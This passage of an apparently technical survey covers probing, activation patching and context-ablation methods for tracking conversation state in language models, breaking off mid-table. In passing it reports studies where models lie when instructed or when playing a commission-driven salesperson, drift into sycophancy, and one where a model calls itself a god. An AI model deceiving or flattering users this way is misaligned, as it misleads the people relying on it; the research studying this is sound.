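Conversation state is a difficult property to use for testing whether a probe stays valid, because the correct label changes from turn to turn. If the probe's output changes, the tester can't easily tell whether the state has changed or the output now means something different. Factuality is easier to use because the correct label stays the same throughout. For example, the statement that sound can't travel through a vacuum is true whatever the speakers have been discussing.

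Lampinen and colleagues used this in their study of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, which kept the probe from succeeding just by recognising the word "Yes". Some questions were generic, about basic science or what kind of system the model is. Others were about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the answer word. They trained it on 90% of the generic questions and held out the other 10% to check it.

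To summarise the results, Lampinen and colleagues computed a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i} \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^{-}$ is the other answer, and $\phi$ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability. A positive margin means the probe scores the factual answers higher overall. The invented scores below show how the margin could change for one generic question and one about the conversation's topic.

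| Question | When asked | Score of factual answer | Score of other answer | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | after it | 2.5 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Do you experience qualia? | before the conversation | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Do you experience qualia? | after it | −2 | 1 | −3 |

The margin for the generic question barely shrinks, while the margin for the other question changes sign. Because the margin is a sum, comparing sets of different sizes requires dividing it by the number of questions. A shift that affects both answers equally also doesn't change the margin. If both scores for the vacuum question fell by 4, its contribution would still be 5, but a probe with a threshold of 0 would classify both answers as non-factual. Similarly, in one of the real conversations, the scores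 of all answers drifted somewhat towards non-factual.

The first test used a short prompt in which the user announces that today is opposite day and the model then gives two false answers. After three turns, the margin on held-out science questions had turned negative. The probe may have learned to detect the answer expected of the model, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled by factual accuracy, and used the new probe in their main experiments.

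The new probe was not robust enough either. The researchers tested it on two scripted conversations, replaying them as if Gemma had written the model's replies and asking their questions at different points. In one, taken from earlier research, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions on each conversation's topic. The chakra conversation is the clearer test because the factual label is disputable for some questions about consciousness.

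Gemma's own answers changed too. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered factually.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

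The probe's output thus changed in the same direction as the model's behaviour. It no longer indicated what was true, but it still gave some information about how the model would answer. The table also shows that a conversation can affect accuracy on an unrelated question. Accuracy on model identity fell from 90% to 63.3% after the chakra conversation, presumably because a model that has just called itself a god is less likely to describe itself as a language model.

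### What makes the reading change

Replaying a script could have effects that a real conversation lacks. To check this, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The margins changed in much the same way, which suggests that testers can run existing labelled dialogues through a model without generating new ones. But this was only one conversation, and the model's own words can matter. When Kamiński and colleagues left the model's replies out of the context, the score of the old single-question probes rose from 0.789 to 0.829 in one model.

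Stories moved the margins much less than conversations did. The margins hardly changed after the model wrote a science fiction story the user had requested about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that gains consciousness and shares the tested model's name, but still far less than after the conversation about consciousness. So unusual content in the context doesn't fully explain the reversals. It seems to matter whether the model has been writing as itself or writing obvious fiction.

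The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B version showed little change on the questions about each topic. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from size itself or from the small model's weaker grasp of the context. Either way, a probe that passes this test on a small model may fail on a larger one. The researchers also reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, but could not use it for the longer conversations. Even with no earlier conversation, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions factually, so they had no reliable baseline for measuring change.

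Intervening on a direction is also risky if its meaning changes. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe at the position just before the answer to predict whether "Yes" or "No" was correct. They then added the probe's direction to the hidden state, a method called steering. With no earlier conversation, steering made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakra conversation, it made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, the effect of steering stayed much the same, so steering that works as expected in one long conversation may not do so in another.

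The study has several limits, most of which Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. Each conversation needed its own questions, so they tested only a few conversations and concepts. They read factuality after the answer had appeared, so they could not easily test whether the model used the information to choose its answer. The steering experiment doesn't settle this because it concerns hidden states at a different position. Asking a question may itself change the hidden states, for example by prompting the model to adopt a different role. The mechanism behind the reversals is also unknown.

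### Role play or changed beliefs

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the model's hidden states change to suit the character it is currently playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. They contrast this with the view of some other researchers, who describe such shifts as changes in something like the model's beliefs.

Their best evidence for role play is a scripted argument between two language models, one of which insists that they are conscious while the other denies it. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma processed the two sides in turn, and it would be odd for a belief to reverse with every change of speaker. The researchers also added a single exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin back towards the factual answers, although it did not become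 positive again.

Results on deliberate lying provide some further support. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told language models either to be honest or to lie, then compared the directions that separated true from false statements under the two instructions, layer by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to rotate apart at about the ninth, and were almost opposite by the late layers. The model apparently retrieved the fact before transforming it to suit the instruction. The same rotation occurred when the model was not told to lie but played a role that gave it a reason to deceive, such as a salesperson on commission.

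Lampinen and colleagues found no layers in Gemma where factuality was already decodable but the reversal in the chakra conversation had not yet happened. The reversal was present as soon as their probe could read factuality reliably, about a third of the way through the model. Such layers should exist if Gemma followed the two-stage pattern that Yang and colleagues describe. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and prompts, and Yang and colleagues did not follow conversations over many turns. But the two-stage pattern can't simply be assumed to hold in long conversations.

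Some evidence supports the belief view. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well a model's belief in a statement holds up across its other beliefs. It tested 12 models on statements about city locations, medicine and word meanings. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, when a user repeatedly challenged statements that the model held to be equally probable, its belief in the less stable ones changed more. An explanation based only on role play would have to account for this difference.

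The disagreement partly depends on what counts as a belief. If a belief is just whatever the model currently represents as true, it can change with every speaker, and the two accounts hardly differ. If a belief has to persist across contexts, the scripted argument is strong evidence for role play. A tester doesn't need to settle the question, because the direction is an unreliable indicator of truth on either account.

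### Behaviour that persists from turn to turn

A conversation can also keep a model in the same pattern of behaviour. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied three such patterns: giving false answers, refusing requests and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). They tested three open-weight models on six datasets. In each conversation, the user asked a series of similar questions, and a program marked whether each reply showed the behaviour.

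From these marks, Simhi and colleagues estimated how often the behaviour continued and how often its absence continued, then added the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(T) = P(+ \mid +) + P(- \mid -)$$

The trace of the table of transition probabilities is the sum of the probabilities that each type of reply is followed by another of the same type. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that test when models refuse, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and did not refuse 67% of the time after a reply that was not a refusal, so the trace is 1.57. If the previous reply made no difference, the trace would be exactly 1. The excess over 1 equals the gap between the refusal rate after a refusal (90%) and the rate after any other reply (33%), which is 57 points. If only the latest reply matters, this gap shrinks by the same factor at every turn, to about 6 points after five turns.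 The mean trace over all six datasets was 1.31.

The other measure comes from the hidden states at the first word of each reply, taken 85% of the way through the layers. Simhi and colleagues averaged the hidden states for replies with the behaviour and for those without it, and calculated the angle between the two averages:

$$\cos\theta_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\bar h_{+} \cdot \bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+} \rVert \, \lVert \bar h_{-} \rVert}$$

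The angle between averages of (3, 0) and (3, 3), for example, would be 45°. In Llama 3.1 8B, the angle was 67° for refusals on SORRY-Bench but only 13° for false answers on the quiz dataset TriviaQA. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the trace and the angle had a Spearman correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean that ranking the combinations by trace and by angle gave the same order.

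Simhi and colleagues describe this as a "geometric trap", in which a wide separation in the hidden states makes it hard for the model to leave its current behaviour. The correlation is weaker evidence for a trap than it seems, because refusals scored high on both measures and false answers low on both, so much of it could come from differences between the three behaviours. When the behaviour changed, the hidden states rotated by 77% of the reference angle on average, which could mean that they kept a trace of the previous turn. But the rotation was 94% for refusals on SORRY-Bench, where behaviour was among the most persistent and a trap should have made the rotation less complete.

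The similarity of the questions is a more serious problem. If two dangerous requests in a row are nearly the same, a model will probably refuse both even if it has no memory of the first. To control for this, Simhi and colleagues compared replies to the same question after different earlier behaviour, but only for Llama 3.1 8B and only with questions that had produced both outcomes. In those results, the two probabilities add up to between 1.03 and 1.20, with an average of 1.10. The earlier behaviour still made a difference, but probably a much smaller one than the main figure of 1.31 suggests.

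When the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated, the mean trace fell to 1.06. The angles stayed about the same, so the strong link between angle and persistence disappeared. A large angle therefore keeps a model in the same behaviour only if the topic also continues, either because a related history has more influence on the model or because similar questions tend to get similar replies.

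### Following the path of the hidden states

Some researchers look at the whole path that the hidden states take through a conversation. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, recorded the hidden state at the end of each user message, which is about as close as a transformer comes to having a context vector. They then measured whether successive changes point in the same direction:

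$$\kappa_t = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t-1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert \, \lVert v_{t-1} \rVert}, \qquad v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

Liang and colleagues' measure of temporal curvature, $\kappa_t$, is 1 if the hidden state keeps moving in a straight line and −1 if it reverses direction. In maths, coding and customer service tasks, it averaged 0.03 to 0.15 lower in failed attempts than in successful ones. Failed attempts also tended to last longer, so the researchers lined up the hidden states by turn number before comparing them.

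Most of the typical values were negative even for successful attempts, which Liang and colleagues interpret as a tendency to reverse the previous update. A simpler explanation may be that the hidden state depends mostly on the latest message. If the hidden state at every turn were an independent random vector around the same average, $\kappa_t$ would be about −0.5, because $h_{t-1}$ enters the two changes with opposite signs. The difference between successful and failed attempts is more informative than the sign.

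Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) also found, in *The Assistant Axis*, that the reading depended heavily on the latest message. They averaged a model's hidden states while it behaved as an ordinary assistant and while it played various characters, and used the difference between the averages as an axis. In coding and writing conversations, the model stayed near the assistant end. All three models tested drifted away from that end when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them on the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

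Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. That is plausible, but messages within a conversation tend to resemble one another, so the latest one also indicates what kind of conversation it is. Because of the drift, a tester needs to vary the topic as well as the number of turns, since a probe that still works after ten turns about code may not work after ten turns about grief.

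Some evidence suggests that a probe's direction also changes with turn number itself. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model debate a choice over ten rounds and trained probes to detect whether one copy agreed with the other. When they trained a separate probe for each turn, each probe's direction was most similar to those of neighbouring turns, and the directions became more stable after the first few turns. Some of this may be an artefact, partly because neighbouring turns come from the same debates. The researchers also accepted turns with as few as five examples of agreement or disagreement, which is very few for estimating a direction in thousands of dimensions.

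The main analysis used one probe trained on all turns together. Its output was still very noisy within a single debate, switching between rising and falling at 54% to 71% of turns, compared with about 67% for a series of independent random numbers. Only the average over many debates showed a clear trend, and in most cases it rose as agreement became more common. The averages also showed that after one copy of the model changed its stated opinion, its hidden states took several turns to become more like those of a copy that had agreed from the start. A tester who saw this delay in a single conversation could easily mistake it for an error in the probe.

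### Checking a probe turn by turn

The most direct check is to train a separate probe of the same kind at each of several turns, then test every probe at all of those turns. The invented results below are for a probe that predicts whether a user wants a cheap or an expensive hotel. Each turn has equal numbers of both, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Probe trained on | Tested on turn 2 | Tested on turn 5 | Tested on turn 8 |
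|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Turn 5 | 72% | 88% | 75% |
| Turn 8 | 52% | 76% | 86% |
| All three turns | 87% | 85% | 83% |

The probe trained on turn 8 shows that the price is still decodable at that turn, although a tester who had only the probe from turn 2 would conclude that the model had lost track of it. The last row shows that one probe can work throughout if its training data covers all the turns, so this is the probe to use for following a conversation. If the probe trained on turn 8 also scored about 50% on that turn, and had enough training examples, the price would be hard for any linear rule to decode there.

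The tester needs to balance the labels within each turn so that the probe can't predict them from the turn number alone. The tester should also use the same conversations at every turn, because only long conversations reach turn 8, and they may differ from short ones in other ways, for instance because the user's first request could not be met. The usual baselines, such as averaged word vectors, need recalculating at each turn, since the user's words provide more information as the conversation goes on.

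Unrelated control questions help show whether a probe has stopped working in general. For conversation state, a good control is a slot that the user sets early and never changes. When the traveller who asked for a cheap hotel in the centre accepts a moderately priced one, the price changes but the area doesn't, so area can serve as the control. If the probes then misread both price and area, the hidden states have probably changed in a way that affects the probes generally. If only the price is wrong, the model may still encode the old value, or the direction for price may have shifted. A price probe trained on later turns can help distinguish these two explanations.

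However, controls cannot prove that a probe is still valid for the subject of the conversation. In the experiments on Gemma, the probe would have passed a test on the generic questions at the same point where it was classifying the relevant answers in reverse. Some of the labelled examples from late turns must therefore be about the subject of the conversation.

The tester should report the results for each turn and how many conversations each result is based on. A probe that scores 95% on the first eight turns and 45% on the last two averages 85%, which looks respectable even though the probe is wrong more than half the time by the end.

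## Testing whether the reply depends on the context

Even if a probe is accurate at every turn, it shows only that the hidden states contain the information, which the model may not use. Neural networks often keep information their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed the encoders for tense on new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. Using the final hidden state of an LSTM, the probe was right 78.4% of the time, only slightly less than the 80.4% it reached when the training data had mixed tenses.

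Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the LSTM started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy after training on the full dataset fell from 74.6% to 63.0%. But networks can also pick up irrelevant information during training. Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task in which only the first letter of each string mattered, and scattered the letter "c" at random among the other letters. A probe still detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, though less accurately when the network was small.

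A dialogue model could keep the topic in the same incidental way, because it receives words such as "hotel" and nothing in training forces it to discard them. The easiest way to find out whether the reply depends on the topic is to change the input. Changing the hidden states gives more specific evidence but is easier to get wrong.

### Damaging the conversation history

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) tested three small models: an LSTM encoder-decoder, the same model with attention, and a two-layer transformer. They trained the models on intact conversations and altered the history only at test time, in ten ways, whereas Saleh and colleagues had shuffled the training conversations. They measured how much each change raised the perplexity of the true reply. The table shows their results on DailyDialog, averaged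 over five training runs.

| Change to the history | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Keep only the last utterance | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Shuffle the utterances | +3.35 | +2.54 | +0.82 |
| Reverse the utterances | +4.04 | +3.31 | +1.25 |
| Delete the first utterance | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Delete the last utterance | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
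| Delete 30% of the words | +1.58 | +2.03 | +1.20 |
| Delete all verbs | +0.87 | +1.37 | +0.63 |
| Delete all nouns | +1.06 | +2.22 | +2.60 |
| Shuffle the words in each utterance | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |
| Reverse the words in each utterance | +3.10 | +3.29 | +0.26 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the rise in loss is

$$\Delta\text{loss} = \ln\frac{\text{perplexity after the change}}{\text{perplexity before it}}$$

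Shuffling the words raises the average loss per token by ln(28.88/28.73) = 0.005 for the transformer and ln(36.27/32.90) = 0.098 for the LSTM. The probability of each correct token therefore falls on average by about 0.5% in the transformer and 9% in the LSTM. The probability of a 15-token reply falls by about 8% in the transformer and 77% in the LSTM.

Converting to loss per token also makes datasets comparable. Sankar and colleagues used three others: PersonaChat, MutualFriends (in which two people work out which friend they have in common) and bAbI (a set of artificial restaurant bookings). Shuffling the utterances raised the transformer's perplexity by 0.38 on bAbI and 0.82 on DailyDialog. But its perplexity on bAbI started at only 1.07, so the loss per token rose by 0.30, about ten times as much as on DailyDialog.

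Sankar and colleagues concluded that the models use far less of the history than they could, and that the transformer may treat the history as a bag of words, ignoring word order. The second conclusion fits the data better than the first. Deleting the nouns hurt the transformer 17 times as much as shuffling the words, so it did use the history's vocabulary. On MutualFriends, keeping only the last utterance nearly tripled its perplexity, from 10.63 to 30.74, which suggests that a model of this kind uses earlier turns when the task requires them.

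Shuffling words is a poor test of whether a model uses the topic. A shuffled conversation about hotels is still recognisably about hotels, so even if a model's replies depended entirely on the topic, they might hardly change. Deleting nouns is a better test, though it also removes details such as names and places.

### What a small or large effect can prove

A model's insensitivity to a change in the context is informative only if the correct reply depends on what the change destroyed. Many replies don't depend on it. For example, a model can predict "You're welcome" from "Thank you" whatever came earlier. *CHARP* (2024) reports that on FaithDial, a dataset in which replies must stick to supplied facts, models trained with only the last one to three turns did almost as well as those trained with the full history. A model could pass such a test without learning to use earlier turns, so testers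 should score the replies that need the history separately. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026), shuffling the turns of training dialogues mainly harmed consistency in the fifth of dialogues that depended most on earlier turns, an effect that could easily be missed in an overall average.

A large effect can also be misleading. On bAbI, shuffling the utterances raised the LSTM's perplexity from 1.28 to about 45, whereas keeping only the last utterance added 1.31 and deleting the last utterance added 4.28. Shuffling keeps all the words, so lost information probably doesn't explain most of the increase. The model probably made confident wrong predictions because it had not been trained on bookings in such a strange order.

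The LSTM's sensitivity to order on DailyDialog is also hard to interpret. Sankar and colleagues suggest that recurrent models may capture the course of a conversation better than transformers, but the LSTM may instead depend on whatever it reads last. Its performance drops little when it sees only the last utterance and a lot when that utterance is removed, so any reordering that moves the last utterance away from the end should also hurt performance.

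One remedy is to train a new model on the damaged text, so that such text is no longer unfamiliar to it. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) did this with Wikipedia articles. Shuffling the words within sentences, or deleting everything except nouns, removed less than 15% of the useful information in the more distant text. This measures what a model could learn to use, which may differ from what an existing dialogue model uses. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) provides a control for testing an existing model, which replaces a stretch of text with random text of the same length. If random text worsens the model's predictions and shuffled text doesn't, the model uses the words but not their order. If neither worsens them, the model probably ignores that stretch.

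### Do large language models use the history?

Several studies from 2026 test whether large language models' replies depend on the context. Unlike the 2019 experiment, which shuffled the history and measured perplexity, they delete or replace parts of the history and judge the replies.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, had GPT-5.4 mini answer the final message of 180 real conversations with and without the earlier turns. Another model judged whether the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do. The answers differed that much in an estimated 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 34% to 56%). On a scale from 0 to 4, answers scored 3.80 with the full conversation and 3.31 without it.

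The 44.7% probably overestimates the history's effect. Tannenbaum generated one answer per condition and did not compare two answers to the same full conversation, so some of the differences may be random variation. When the model received a short summary of the earlier turns, 30.8% of its answers still differed materially from those based on the full conversation, although they scored almost the same (3.78). The lower score without any history is better evidence that the model used the history.

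Huang, Choshen and colleagues (*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, 2026) shortened the histories of real chats for four models, including GPT-5.2. Deleting the whole history clearly made replies worse, but replies based on only the latest exchange were often as good as those based on the full history. They classified 36.4% of the later user messages as self-contained, which helps explain why the models often didn't need the older messages.

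A model's own earlier replies can even make its later ones worse. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had users reveal a task over several turns, then replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and replayed the same user messages. Across five models and six kinds of task, the average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. The gain might have come from the shorter history, so in a smaller sample they also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was practically the same, at 0.068 compared with 0.069 for a single "Acknowledged".

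Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. The final score stayed the same after 57.6% of these edits, rose after 31.5% and fell after 10.8%. Conversations chosen because they went badly tend to go better when replayed, even without edits, so they replayed 40 of the conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, both with and without the edits. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average. This control matters because even with random sampling switched off, only 72% of the strongest effects stayed in the same category (better, worse or unchanged) over three runs.

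The broad 2019 claim that dialogue models make little use of the history therefore doesn't hold for large language models. A weaker version does hold, since they can often reply just as well without most of it. The bag-of-words explanation also seems less likely for them. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly two models arrange the same sentences in their hidden states. The similarity was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases and only 0.22 when it received the same words scrambled. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, so the sensitivity to word order develops in later layers. These results concern hidden states, so they don't show whether word order affects the replies.

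### Removing a label from the hidden states

Damaging the input can change many things at once. For example, deleting the nouns from a conversation about hotels removes the topic, the city and the price range. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead removed information about one label from the model's hidden states and measured how its predictions changed.

The method begins with an ordinary linear probe. If the probe reads the label along a single direction $w$, the tester subtracts the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along it:

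$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

For example, if $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $h$ = (2, 1), then $w \cdot h$ = 2 and $h'$ = (0.8, −0.6). The product $w \cdot h'$ is 0, so this probe can no longer predict the label from $h'$. A new probe may still predict it using another direction, so the tester trains one on the changed vectors, removes its direction, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. For a label with many classes, such as topic, each probe has one direction per class, and the tester removes them all at once.

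Removing directions can harm a model even if the directions are unrelated to the label. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. They tested BERT on its original task of predicting hidden words. The table shows some of their results, in per cent except for the number of directions.

| Label removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words predicted: intact model | Words predicted: random directions removed | Words predicted: label removed |
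|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Probes identify part of speech and the start of a phrase about equally well, although guessing is right more often for phrase starts (59%) than for part of speech (32%). But removing part-of-speech information from BERT's last layer lowered its score by 24 points, while removing phrase-start information lowered it by less than one. At that layer, BERT evidently depends much more on part of speech than on phrase starts.

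The last row shows why the random control is necessary. BERT's hidden states have 768 numbers, so the 820 directions must overlap, and removing that many destroys nearly everything. Removing random directions did just as much damage, so this result isn't evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

To test an HRED for topic, the tester would remove the topic from the context vector $s_m$ before the decoder receives it. The true reply isn't needed. The tester can compare the model's word probabilities before the change, $P$, with those after it, $P'$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

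$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

Here $w$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed. If the model uses the topic, removing it should change the probabilities more than removing random directions, and should affect words such as "museum" more than "the". In a transformer, the tester would have to remove the topic at every position in the conversation. Otherwise the model can recover it by attending to an untouched position.

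The method removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers may recover the label from what remains. In one experiment, Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, and probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points. An unchanged reply after a removal at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the label. The method also removes anything that correlates with the label. If most conversations about tourism mention money, removing the topic may also remove some information about the price.

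### Swapping hidden states between two conversations

A swap, usually called activation patching, replaces the topic with another one instead of erasing it. The tester runs a model on one conversation, saves a hidden state, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes a second conversation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, because the swap can only reveal the effect of what differs between them.

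In one invented conversation, a woman tells a friend that her holiday starts on Monday, and in another she says that her job does. The rest is identical. The friend asks whether she is excited, and she says yes and asks what she should bring. The tester starts the reply with "You should bring a" and subtracts the model's score for "notebook" as the next word from its score for "towel". The result is 4 in the holiday conversation and −3 in the job conversation.

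The tester now runs the job conversation and replaces the hidden state at the last position, in a middle layer, with one from another conversation. The effect is the share of the gap that the swap closes:

$$\text{share} = \frac{m_{\text{swap}} - m_{\text{job}}}{m_{\text{holiday}} - m_{\text{job}}}$$

where $m$ is the score for "towel" minus the score for "notebook". The results might look like this:

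| Source of the inserted hidden state | Score difference | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0% |
| The holiday conversation | 2.6 | 80% |
| A conversation about a trip to Crete, without the word "holiday" | 1.9 | 70% |
| Another conversation about a new job | −2.8 | 3% |
| A conversation about a soup recipe | −0.2 | 40% |

The second row shows that information in this hidden state can change the reply. The Crete conversation, which controls for vocabulary, has almost the same effect, so the model seems to use something more general than the word "holiday". Using the hidden state from the other job conversation tests whether one from any different conversation would disturb the reply, and here it hardly does.

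The soup recipe has nothing to do with holidays, yet it closes 40% of the gap because it erases the preference for "notebook", which brings the difference close to 0. Erasing that preference could close up to 43% of the gap in this example, so closing a moderate share is not enough evidence. The tester should also check that the score for "towel" has risen, as well as that the score for "notebook" has fallen.

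The layer and position of the swap also matter. Swapping the hidden state at the word "holiday" before the first layer is the same as changing the word in the input. Swapping it at the last position after the final layer always closes the whole gap, because the model computes the next word from that hidden state alone. Neither result shows whether the hidden states encode topic, so the useful evidence comes from the layers in between.

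The tester should also do the reverse swap, inserting the job conversation's hidden state into the holiday conversation. This tests whether the holiday conversation's hidden state is necessary for its original reply, whereas the first swap tests whether a hidden state is sufficient to change the reply. The two swaps can give different results. If "towel" is still more likely after the second swap, the model may have attended to the word "holiday" again in a later layer.

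In a basic HRED, swapping the whole context vector has the same effect as swapping the whole history, so the tester learns nothing new. A more informative test swaps only the part of the vector along the directions that a topic probe uses, but partial swaps also have problems.

### Blocking attention to part of the conversation

In a transformer, the tester can also set the attention weights to one sentence to zero, without editing the hidden states directly. In the invented example, this would be the sentence about the holiday. Blocking it only for the reply may have no effect, because the hidden states of the later utterances may already contain the topic. Blocking it for all later positions also prevents those utterances from picking up the topic from it. If "towel" loses its advantage only in the second case, the topic reaches the reply through those utterances. As a control, the tester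 blocks a neutral sentence of the same length.

Blocking part of the context has an advantage over deleting it, because deletion also shifts the position of everything that follows. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, masked the models' earlier replies but kept the position numbers of the remaining text fixed, to separate the effect of losing the replies from the effect of shifting the text after them.

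Li and colleagues tried both kinds of blocking on Qwen3-14B and swapped hidden states at the end of the last user message. The results differed between tasks, and the confidence intervals for the swaps included zero in a second sample. Replacing an earlier reply clearly changed some outcomes, but they could not trace the effect to one mechanism. These methods may give clearer results for a narrower property, such as the value of a single slot.

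### How swaps can mislead

A partial swap can create a hidden state that the model would never produce itself. Suppose all of a model's natural vectors have a length of at most 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which has a length of about 1.41. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention pushed hidden states outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But in a small network they constructed, an intervention flipped the decision as expected by activating a unit that stayed inactive for all natural inputs, which is not how the network normally reaches that decision.

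*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related illusion that can occur when testers swap vector components along a single direction. Suppose the first number in a toy vector is 1 for holidays and −1 for jobs, but doesn't affect the reply. The second number would affect the reply, but it is always 0 in real conversations. The tester now replaces the job vector's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the holiday vector's. This turns the job vector from (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the reply changes. The tester would conclude that the model uses the topic, although it never does in a real conversation.

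Swaps can also miss information that the model uses. When an intervention disables one part of a network, another part may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. The choice of measure can also hide effects, because raising a word's score by 2 can increase its probability by 40 percentage points or by only 1, depending on its starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that results can depend on how the tester alters the input, and recommends replacing words with comparable ones, such as "holiday" with "job".

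Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far an intervention moves the hidden states from their natural range and to repeat the intervention in different contexts. For dialogue, that means testing many pairs of conversations, with different wording and lengths. Varying the length matters because steering Gemma towards "Yes" made it more likely to answer "No" after the chakra conversation.

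## Conversation state in current language models

Dokme and Heck's test of whether language models encode and use conversation state is the most complete so far because it applies both probes and interventions to the same models. They studied eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, on conversations from MultiWOZ and SGD. They also sorted the models' mistakes by likely cause and built a program that corrects some of them.

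Older booking systems wrote out the state as a list of slots and values before searching a database. The eight models instead receive the conversation and an instruction, and directly write a search query such as "domain: hotel; area: centre; pricerange: moderate". Until they start writing, any record of the state has to be in their hidden states.

### One booking with a changed price

In a conversation generated from one of Dokme and Heck's templates, a user asks for a cheap hotel and, when the clerk asks about the area, picks the centre. The user then asks for a moderate price instead, and the clerk notes the change. The user's last message confirms the change in one version, and in the other it tells the clerk to ignore the change and keep the first price range. The words "cheap" and "moderate" are in the same positions in both versions, but the correct price is "moderate" in the first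 and "cheap" in the second.

A tester can look for the price at the word "cheap", at the word "moderate", or at the decision site, the last position before the model writes its query. The table shows how well probes did at such positions, using hidden states from a layer about 70% of the way through each model. The scores come from large sets of conversations, and each range covers all eight models.

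| What the probe predicts | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain, such as hotel | decision site | F1 92.6–97.6% |
| Slots the user has constrained | decision site | F1 75.2–80.8% |
| Information the user has requested | decision site | F1 66.2–80.2% |
| Exact value | where the user stated it | 96.1–99.3% |
| Exact value | decision site, three turns later | 18.2–31.3% |
| Exact value | just after the slot's name in the query | 61.8–94.2% |
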